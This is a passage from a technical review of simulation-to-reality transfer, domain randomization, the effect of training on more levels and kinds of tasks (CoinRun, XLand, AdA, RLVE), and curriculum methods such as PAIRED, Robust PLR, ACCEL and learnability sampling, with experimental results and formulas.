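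Researchers have used output corrections for the air forces on fast drones, which standard propeller models don't fully capture.

ASAP, a 2025 project by He, Gao and colleagues on agile humanoid movement, corrects the actions sent to the simulated robot. The team first trained policies in simulation to imitate human motions, then ran them on a real Unitree G1 and recorded the results. A second network learned the change δ to the actions that made the simulated robot follow the recorded movements. The team added this network to the simulator and trained the policies further, then removed the network and ran the policies on the real robot again. For example, if a real ankle is weaker than the simulated one, δ weakens the simulated ankle's commands, and the policy learns to push harder.

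A residual model can represent errors that no setting of the simulator's parameters would reproduce, but only for movements like those in the recordings. Its correction is unreliable for other movements, so randomization can still be useful in a corrected simulator.

### Measuring or randomizing

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomization directly. They used a second simulator in place of reality. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess for both was 1.0. They varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the training range from zero to 50% either side of the estimate, and repeated each combination ten times. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

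| Measurement runs | Training range | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | 50% either side of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | 0.3 to 3.0, which includes the truth | −749 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |

Ten runs were enough for nearly all of the improvement. Once the engineer had any data, widening the range made the score worse, by 165 to 198 points at the widest setting. The range from 0.3 to 3.0 included the true pendulum but was hardly better than the wrong guess.

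These results favour measuring first, but the experiment was unusually well suited to measurement. The simulator could match reality exactly, and only two numbers were unknown. Every policy trained for the same 75,000 steps, which may be too few for a wide range, and apparently had no memory to help it identify its pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to matter more when no setting of the simulator fits. They didn't test using the runs for further training in the target world, so it remains unclear how to divide runs between measurement and training. Since randomization uses no robot time, engineers can measure what they can and then randomize whatever remains uncertain.

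### Checking whether simulation predicts reality

All these choices would be easier if a better score in simulation reliably meant a better score on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure of this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Test N policies in both worlds, and call their simulated scores $x_i$ and their real scores $y_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

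where the bars denote averages. A value near 1 means that simulation ranks and spaces the policies much as reality does, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores are no guide.

The coefficient is about 0.97 for the five box-pushing methods above. It is undefined for the four of OpenAI's ADR policies that reached the maximum median in simulation, because their simulated scores don't vary. The difference probably lies in the tests, since a simulated test that every policy passes can't help anyone choose between them. The box-pushing policies faced the full range of simulated worlds, which was hard enough to separate them.

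Simulated success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be far too high, as when rates of 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation correspond to 40%, 30% and 20% in reality. Another check needs no new real trials. Engineers replay recorded real actions in the simulator and average the squared distance between the simulated and recorded states. A large error suggests that the simulator is inaccurate, but this check covers only the recorded movements.

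Real scores are uncertain too, because robot trials are slow and many experiments stop at ten. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. Even 10 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 70%. Comparing policies is even harder. If one policy's true success rate is 70% and another's is 50%, the better policy will tie or lose about one time in four when each gets ten trials. Engineers would need about 93 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

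## Does training on more tasks make an agent better at tasks it has never seen?

Randomizing the physics of a simulation prepares a policy for new versions of one task, so an arm that has learned to push boxes with any centre of mass can still only push boxes. Varying the tasks too might teach the agent something that helps with tasks it has never practised. Experiments since 2018 show clearly that agents trained on more levels of a game do better on new levels of that game. The evidence that training on more kinds of task helps with new kinds is more recent and weaker.

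### Levels, kinds of task and practice

"More diverse training" can mean more levels of the same game, such as 10,000 mazes instead of 100, or more kinds of task, such as mazes, races and card games. Often the agent also practises for longer. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "environment scaling" for several of these, from collecting more attempts at a fixed set of tasks to building new worlds with different rules.

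A fair experiment changes only one of these quantities. Suppose an agent trains for 2 million episodes. With 100 levels, it plays each level about 20,000 times, and with 16,000 levels, only 125 times. If it does better on new levels after training on 16,000, the number of levels must be the reason, because the total practice was the same. If each level had instead received the same number of episodes, the agent with more levels would also have practised 160 times as much. To test the effect of more kinds of task, researchers should likewise compare 20,000 problems of one kind with 5,000 of each of four kinds.

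Testing an agent on new mazes can show that it has learned to solve mazes, but not that it can learn other games. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a stricter test, training language models on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing them on others such as Mastermind. The rules differ so much that a strategy memorized in training is of little use.

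### How many levels does one game need?

Until about 2018, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the levels used for training. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right, which later proved important for what agents learn to pursue. A program generates each level from a number, so the number of levels is practically unlimited.

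They trained each agent for 256 million time steps, regardless of the number of training levels, then tested it on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs, for a simple three-layer network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Simple network: training levels | Simple network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
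|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of them but only two-thirds of new levels. The deeper network had no advantage with so few training levels, but when both trained on 4,000, it scored 17 points higher on new levels. The difference between training and test scores can be misleading by itself. It shrank to under two points for the simple network, partly because that network got worse at its training levels.

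Other games needed more levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to remember where it has been, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones. The difference between training and test scores disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes. In a harder version of CoinRun with coins scattered over many platforms, an agent trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. With unlimited training levels, the agent scored 15.9 on new ones, so adding levels still helped after the difference had nearly disappeared.

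The training score in that game fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. In ordinary image recognition, more training examples usually make the training score worse. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, because skills learned on easy levels carry over to harder ones.

As well as adding levels, two other changes improved agents' scores on new levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, covering parts of the image with randomly coloured rectangles helped, much as visual randomization helps robots. Making some of the agent's actions random helped more.

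In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) extended the work to 16 games with the Procgen benchmark, from which Ghosh and colleagues later took their games. Cobbe's team trained agents for 200 million steps per game on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Larger networks again did better on new levels.

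The researchers also presented the levels in a fixed order, as many older video games do. An agent started at level 1 and moved on only when it succeeded. In most games it became good at the first several levels, but it rarely got past level 20. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Varying the rules: XLand

Every new level in CoinRun and Procgen came from the same generator as the training levels and had the same goal. DeepMind's XLand also varies the goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each XLand task from a world, a game and a set of other players.

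A program generates the world by placing ramps, walls and platforms on a grid so that they connect, then adding cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player gets a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three. The game consists of a goal for each player, built by combining simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing" with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. The agent receives its goal as an input and gets one point for every time step in which the goal is met, up to 900 in a two-minute episode. The other players are earlier agents and players that do nothing or move at random.

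Most random combinations are either trivial or hopeless for a beginner, so before training on a task, the program ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It kept the task only if the agent usually beat the random policy, couldn't have succeeded by luck, and did not already score highly. Several agents trained side by side with different thresholds, and the program copied the settings of the more successful ones. After each of the first four rounds of training, new agents began by imitating the best one so far.

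For the final test, the team held out 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of other players. It also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag. The final agent, which had trained on about 700,000 games, earned some reward in every test task that was possible. On the hand-written tasks it averaged 585 points out of 900.

Earning some reward is a weak test, since the agent only has to meet its goal for a single time step. Some of the hand-written games also resembled games from training. The agent had never played hide and seek, for example, but it had trained on games in which its goal was to see another player. Still, it coped with situations that the generator could not produce. In one episode, no ramp led to the platform it had to reach. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, then froze the slab in place and walked up. This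 is only one episode, and the agent may have been lucky.

XLand shows that the choice of training tasks matters. When the team sampled tasks without filtering them, the agent's score on its weaker games (the 10th percentile) fell by about 65%. The team didn't compare training on few games with training on many, so the results don't show how much the number of tasks matters.

### AdA: learning a new task within minutes

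The goal and the rules of the world were not hidden from the 2021 agent. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that transform objects, some of them partly or completely hidden. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent has to experiment to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination may destroy something it needs.

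The agent, AdA, gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after each trial but AdA's memory does not, so it can carry what it learned into the next trial. Like OpenAI's robot hand, AdA adapts at test time while its weights stay fixed, but it has to discover rules instead of friction.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and on 58 that people wrote by hand, 30 of them for a single player. AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the generated single-player tasks. On the 30 hand-written ones, it improved about as quickly as human players, who were hampered by a lagging connection. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. XLand's generated tasks very rarely require this, which suggests that AdA's abilities still depended on what the generator produced.

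Bauer and colleagues then varied the training:

| What they varied | Range | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the task pool | 200 million or 25 billion tasks | Higher scores with the larger pool, especially for the larger network |
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Steady improvement, greatest with many trials |
| Memory | 100 to 700 stored steps per layer | Steady improvement, greatest with many trials |
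| Choice of tasks | Uniform, filtered, or by estimated regret | Both selective methods far ahead of uniform sampling |

The sizes of the task pools are somewhat misleading. The smaller pool combines 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. AdA's main single-player run lasted 100 billion steps, or about 150 million episodes if trials and episodes were of average length. That is too few to play every task in even the smaller pool once. In the smaller pool, the agent repeatedly met the same worlds and games in new combinations. The experiment is therefore better described as increasing the number of worlds and games about tenfold than as increasing the number of tasks 125-fold.

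A network with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. It did better only when it began by imitating a smaller teacher. A longer memory helped with long sequences of trials only if the agents had also trained on long sequences. Agents that trained with at most six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials, while those that trained with up to 24, and had enough memory, kept improving for more than half an hour.

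### Which of these curves are scaling laws?

Bauer and colleagues say that they found scaling laws for network size and memory. In machine learning, a scaling law is a simple formula that fits results over a wide range of sizes and predicts results at sizes nobody has tried. The usual form is a power law,

$$\text{error}=a\,N^{-b},$$

where N is the size and a and b are constants. Each doubling of N then multiplies the error by the same factor.

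The curve for network size comes closest to a scaling law, since it is roughly straight on logarithmic axes. But the largest network, with 265 million parameters, is only 44 times the size of the smallest, with 6 million. That is less than two orders of magnitude, not the three stated in the paper. The networks were also still improving when training stopped, and they all began by imitating the same 23-million-parameter teacher. The memory curve covers a factor of seven. Both trends are useful, but neither range is wide enough to justify predictions about much larger agents. The task-pool result certainly doesn't establish a scaling law, because it has only two data points and any two points lie on a line.

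CoinRun has many more data points, and they don't follow a power law either. The deeper network's failure rate on new levels fell by 23% when the number of training levels doubled from 500 to 1,000, by 55% from 2,000 to 4,000, and by 18% from 8,000 to 16,000. The last doubling could not have helped much, since even an agent trained on unlimited levels failed 1.7% of the time. An engineer can use these curves to estimate how many levels CoinRun needs, but not how many another game needs.

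### From memorizing tasks to learning them

The effect of increasing the number of tasks is easier to see in simpler experiments without actions or rewards. A network receives examples from an unfamiliar task and has to predict the next answer, again with its weights fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, created thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels with a random matrix A and shuffled the labels, so that a scrambled "3" might have the label 7. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on sequences of these scrambled images with their labels. As they increased the number of tasks, its behaviour went through three phases:

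1. With few tasks, the network memorized them. It recognized a scrambled digit immediately, and further examples made no difference.
2. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. It improved during a sequence, but only on tasks from training.
3. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from their examples.

In the third phase, a network trained only on digits could learn to classify pictures of clothing. After 99 examples it was right 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a standard learning algorithm that updated a network's weights after each example. On small colour photographs it reached only 19%, where guessing would give 10%. The amount of information the network could carry from one example to the next limited its performance more than its number of parameters did.

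Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a problem in which the best possible answers are known. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers w. The network receives up to 16 examples of inputs x and outputs

$$y=w\cdot x+\text{noise},$$

and predicts each output from the examples before it. Training uses M different values of w. A network that assumes every task comes from those M should weigh each by how well it fits the examples so far:

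$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\,(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A network that allows for any w should use ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of X are the inputs so far and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the hidden list has just one number, w, training included only the values 1 and 4, and the new task has w = 2. As examples accumulate, the first formula's estimate converges to 1, the training value closest to 2, while ridge regression's estimate approaches 2.

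Raventós and colleagues trained every network on the same total of 128 million sequences and varied only M. Up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the first formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its behavior moved gradually toward ridge regression. They then held M fixed and trained the network on two and four times as much data. The extra data made the network worse on new tasks when M was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, and better when M was above it.

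This separates the effect of variety from the effect of practice more cleanly than any of the game experiments. It may also explain why, when Ghosh and colleagues trained a Procgen agent on only 50 mazes, its score on new mazes fell as training went on, as one would expect below such a threshold.

The result above the threshold is odd because the first formula is the best possible solution for the training tasks. A network that uses ridge regression does better on new tasks because it has failed to minimize its training error. Chen and colleagues' theory of domain randomization assumes that training finds the optimum for the simulated worlds. That assumption is safe if the real world is one of them, but if training covers only a sample of worlds that excludes the real one, a policy that is exactly optimal for the sample may do worse in the real world than one that isn't.

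The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the number of hidden values doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, which is encouraging because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. There is no reason to expect the same figures for robots or games.

### Millions of machines in two dimensions

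XLand's tasks involve moving through rooms and handling objects. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) wanted one agent to control many different machines. Every level consists of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters in a two-dimensional world, and the goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. A level can be a walking robot, a pinball table or a spacecraft that has to land.

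A program generated tens of millions of random levels and discarded those that were solved even when the agent did nothing. Many of the remaining levels were impossible, so the training algorithm regularly tested the agent on new levels and favoured those the agent solved only some of the time. After 5 billion steps, the team tested the agent on 74 human-designed levels. Without further training, it solved most of the small levels and some of the medium-sized ones. On the large levels it improved slowly and unevenly, probably in part because more of the large random levels were impossible.

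The agent had never seen the 74 test levels, but the generator could in principle have produced any of them. The test therefore shows that practice on random contraptions carries over to sensible machines, which are a tiny and unusual part of what the generator can produce. It doesn't show that the agent can handle new kinds of physics. The experiment also didn't vary the number of levels, so it can't show whether the agent benefited from variety or just from practice.

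When the generally trained agent practiced further on a single hard level, it learned much faster than an agent trained from scratch. It also solved some levels on which training from scratch made no progress.

### Language models in generated environments

Since 2025, developers have applied the same idea to language models. Here, an environment is a program that sets problems and checks the answers, or a set of software tools the model can use to complete a task.

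Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand for *RLVE*, with tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku and finding integrals. Each environment can generate unlimited problems at adjustable difficulty. Training starts with the easiest problems, and when the model gets at least 90% right at the current highest level, the program adds a harder level. This resembles how OpenAI's ADR widened its ranges for the robot hand.

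Researchers trained models on collections of different sizes drawn from 256 environments, then tested them on 50 others. Models trained on larger collections consistently did better. This is stronger evidence than results on new levels of one game, because the held-out environments contain different kinds of problems, although the same team wrote both sets in the same style.

They then trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 environments. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead raised the score by only 0.49 points, even with more than three times the computing power. The model had already stopped improving on its original problems, so the comparison shows that new problems can help more than further practice on old ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number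 of environments, because the new training also adjusted the difficulty of the problems.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. One model trained on 20,000 programming problems of a single kind, and another on 20,000 problems of four kinds. The second model did better on mathematics tests, which neither had trained for. Because both trained on the same number of problems, the improvement must come from the variety, unless some of the four kinds are better practice than the kind the first model trained on.

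Two other studies increased the number of environments in which models learn to use software tools. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of environments grew from 0 to 1,978. The score rose fastest between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. Gains varied widely between tests. Success at web search rose from 7% to 47%, which apparently accounts for about half of the total gain.

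*EnvFactory* (2026) compared 50, 75 and 85 environments and also reports diminishing returns, because going from 75 to 85 brought a smaller gain than going from 50 to 75. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful. Training with fewer environments may also have meant training on fewer tasks, in which case the study can't separate the effects of environment count and task count.

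### Randomizing a language model's tools

Software tools fail in ways that simplified training environments leave out. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, treat this as a gap between simulation and reality and apply domain randomization to it. They altered 199 tasks in which a model has to call the right tool, using 22 kinds of changes. Some add typing errors or rephrase the request. Others add a distractor, such as a second tool with the same name but the wrong inputs, or give a slow or expensive tool a name that suggests it is fast or cheap. The rest make the first call fail, for example with a timeout, to test whether the model retries correctly.

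Across 21 models, noisy text lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, tool errors lowered it by about 30, and misleading tool information lowered it by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Most of the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so these results don't cover the strongest systems of late 2026.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 disturbed examples, and compared it with a model trained the same way on clean ones. The disturbed examples included noisy text, distractors and misleading information. The researchers left out tool errors to test whether robustness would carry over to a kind of disturbance that was not in the training data.

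| | Before this training | Trained on clean examples | Trained on disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Loss from noisy text | 1.4 points | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss from distractors | 19.5 points | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Loss from misleading tool information | 44.6 points | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Loss from tool errors | 23.7 points | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Randomization reduced the loss from tool errors by about 27% compared with clean training, although no training example contained a tool error. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. In some 1,200 trials, the model trained on clean examples responded to a tool error 380 times by giving up and telling the user that the tool had failed. The model trained on disturbed examples did this about 240 times, but it also made 34 more wrong calls.

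The first column suggests that part of the benefit of randomized training was that it mostly avoided the harm done by clean training. Tool errors lowered the original model's accuracy by 23.7 points, about the same as after randomized training, while clean training made the model more fragile. Randomized training also raised accuracy under tool errors to 41%, from 37% for the original model, so avoiding that harm doesn't explain the whole gain.

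Zhou and colleagues also compared training on the kind of problem being tested with training on other kinds. A model trained on clean examples correctly completed 18.8% of the tasks with misleading tool information. Training with noisy text and distractors raised this to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading information, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training with only noisy text and distractors therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement achieved when misleading information was included.

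## Should training worlds be drawn at random or chosen for the learner?

Zhou and colleagues' language model gained most from training on the kind of disturbance it would later face, but a random generator may produce the important cases only rarely. For example, a program that scatters 50 blocks over a grid of 169 squares will hardly ever form the long walls of a maze, so an agent trained there mostly learns to walk around single blocks.

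Many random worlds also teach the learner little, like the XLand tasks that were trivial or hopeless for a beginner. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives this as the reason sampling levels uniformly can be inefficient. Impossible worlds may even harm learning. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker that lost 100 points for falling. They suspect that, on terrain that was mostly too hard, agents learned to avoid falling instead of trying to move forward.

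OpenAI's ADR and the task selection for AdA both adjusted the training worlds to the learner. Research on unsupervised environment design treats this as a general problem, in which a teacher program chooses the levels a student policy trains on. The methods differ mainly in what the teacher is designed to maximize.

### Average score, worst score and worst regret

Suppose a walking robot may face flat ground, stairs or ice, and engineers must choose one of three policies. The last row gives the best score any policy could reach in each world.

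| Policy | Flat | Stairs | Ice | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 20 | 0 | **40** | 0 | 60 |
| Timid | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | **10** | 70 |
| Balanced | 60 | 50 | 4 | 38 | 4 | **40** |
| Best possible | 100 | 80 | 10 | | | |

Uniform randomization favours the bold policy, which has the highest average score. A teacher that looks for the lowest score always chooses ice, so it favours the timid policy, although no policy can do well on ice and the timid one misses most of the score available on flat ground. Regret is the best possible score in a world minus the policy's own score there. The balanced policy's regrets are 40, 30 and 6, and its largest regret is lower than that of either other policy. Choosing a policy this way is called minimax regret, and it is the worst-case objective that Hu and colleagues studied as an alternative to domain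 randomization.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which maximizing the average score selects a policy that fails in one world, however the training worlds are weighted. There are five worlds, and a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in every world. Each of five others scores 0 in a different world and 100 in the other four. Under any weighting, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, which beats the reliable policy's 75. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy because its regret is 25 in every world, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in the world where it fails.

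This works only if policies can't randomize. A policy that picked one of the five risky strategies at random each episode would average 80 in every world. Its regret would be only 20, but it would still fail in one episode in five.

### An adversary that pushes the robot

The simplest teacher tries to make the student fail. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force on the robot. Unexpected friction, for example, is a force against the direction of motion. They therefore trained a second network to push the robot:

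1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy to earn reward despite the pushes.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the adversary, whose reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed.
3. Repeat.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tested policies trained against an adversary that pushes the robot, using five simulated tasks. Even without any pushes, the best policy trained this way scored 5,854 with a two-legged walker, against 5,418 for ordinary training, and 5,444 against 5,093 with a running robot. The other three tasks showed little or no difference. The adversarially trained policies also kept more of their reward when the robots' mass or friction changed after training. But the ordinary policies had trained with one fixed mass and friction, so the experiment doesn't show that an adversary beats domain randomization.

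Engineers have to limit the adversary's strength, because a strong enough one can always prevent success. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which makes training unstable. A single adversary may also be too predictable. According to *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a robot can learn to brace against one particular push and become unstable when the push stops. Training against several adversaries made policies harder for new adversaries to exploit.

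### PAIRED

Maximizing regret avoids impossible levels, since a level that nobody can solve has a regret of zero. Computing regret requires the best possible score, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second student in a method called PAIRED. A generator builds the levels, the protagonist is the policy that engineers want to use, and the antagonist is the second student:

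1. The generator builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks.
2. Both students attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to increase this difference, and trains both students to do better.

The reward also favours levels that are only just too hard. A student that reaches the goal after M of T steps scores 1 − 0.9M/T. If the protagonist fails, the generator earns 0.91 when the antagonist needs 25 of 250 steps, but only 0.28 when it needs 200. The generator therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve, and has to build harder ones as the protagonist improves.

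Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed, with 50 attempts per method. On Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of attempts, those trained against an adversary that simply minimized their score in 10%, and those trained with uniform randomization in none. On Maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. All the methods did well on simple layouts with scattered blocks. PAIRED's advantage appeared on mazes with structure that random placement almost never creates.

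In another experiment, a simulated one-legged hopper trained while an adversary twisted its joints. Once the limit on the adversary's strength reached its maximum, the score-minimizing adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Dennis and colleagues analyze PAIRED at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They prove that the protagonist then follows a minimax-regret policy, provided that no other combination of level and antagonist would produce a larger regret. If rewards also clearly separate success from failure, and a single policy can solve every solvable level, the protagonist solves them all.

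Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Without the condition on the antagonist, they can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which could be true even if both failed on stairs. As with domain randomization, the guarantee covers only worlds that the simulator can produce.

### Replaying and editing levels

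Training a generator is slow and difficult. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) instead keeps random levels that seem useful and returns to them. It draws each replayed level from

$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C,$$

where $P_S$ favours levels with high scores for learning potential, $P_C$ favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, and ρ sets the balance. The second part is needed because old scores become unreliable as the policy changes.

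Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, turned this into a regret method, Robust PLR:

1. Choose at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. If the level is new, run the policy on it and estimate its regret, but don't train on it. Store the level if the estimate is high enough.
3. If it is a stored level, train on it and update its estimate.

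Training on new random levels pulls the policy toward doing well on average rather than minimizing its worst regret. Suppose a fraction p of training comes from replayed levels and scores lie between 0 and 1. At equilibrium, the policy's worst regret is then within 2(1−p) of the best achievable. With p = 0.9 the bound is 0.2, and with p = 0.5 it is 1, which any policy satisfies. Training only on replayed levels closes the gap if the regret estimates are right, even though discarding the experience from new levels seems wasteful.

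Jiang and colleagues use two estimates. Both rely on a value network V, which predicts future reward. Positive value loss averages how far results exceeded the prediction:

$$\mathrm{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\max\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\Big),\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The other, MaxMC, takes the agent's highest score on the level so far and subtracts the predicted score. If the agent once scored 0.9 and the network predicts 0.3, the estimate is 0.6. A solvable level that the agent has never solved gets no credit, because its highest score so far is still zero.

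ACCEL, the method of Parker-Holder and colleagues, also edits levels, starting from empty rooms. After the student trains on a stored level, the program makes a small change to it, such as adding or removing a few blocks, and stores the new version if its estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so a level close to a useful one is probably useful too.

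The team tested the agents in mazes on a 51-by-51 grid, far larger than in training. ACCEL succeeded in 53% of attempts and Robust PLR in 25%, while uniform randomization, PAIRED and a score-minimizing adversary all failed. With the two-legged walker, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, almost three times as much as Robust PLR, the next best method. By removing parts of ACCEL, the team found that editing helped in both tasks, but starting with simple levels mattered more for the walker.

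### Poor estimates of regret

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked what these estimates measure. They took 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved, and compared each estimate with the agent's success rate p. MaxMC tended to rise slightly with success, although true regret falls as success rises. Positive value loss was so noisy that it prioritized mastered levels as well as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value network predicts badly because the robot senses so little of its surroundings.

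They proposed scoring levels by learnability instead:

$$\text{learnability}=p(1-p).$$

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) scores each level by its learnability, which is the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate. This is 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for levels it always or never solves. SFL typically tries the policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then makes 50 training updates, drawing half the levels from this set and half at random, and repeats the selection.

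On single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on each policy's own worst levels. SFL also did best on multi-robot navigation, where the regret methods did not beat uniform randomization. Results in two grid-world tasks were consistent with this.

One comparison suggests that the problem is how regret is estimated, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues removed all unsolvable levels and scored the rest by 1−p, which is close to true regret in this task. The resulting policy did about as well as SFL. With unsolvable levels included, the same score worked badly because those levels scored highest.

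Learnability has weaknesses too. If success on a level depends on a coin toss, p stays at one half and the level always looks useful, so Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a hard but solvable level scores zero until the agent first solves it. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a 90% chance of failing all ten attempts. The paper's method instead trains a classifier to predict which conditions are feasible.

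Among later papers, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability, while *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) try to estimate regret more accurately.

### When the worst level cannot improve

Even with perfect regret estimates, a teacher that maximizes regret can get stuck on environments where the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose a prize worth 100 points lies behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. The best it can do is guess, so its expected regret is 50 whichever door is right. Its regret on some ordinary mazes is 30, which practice could reduce to zero. The teacher keeps choosing the doors and never returns to the mazes.

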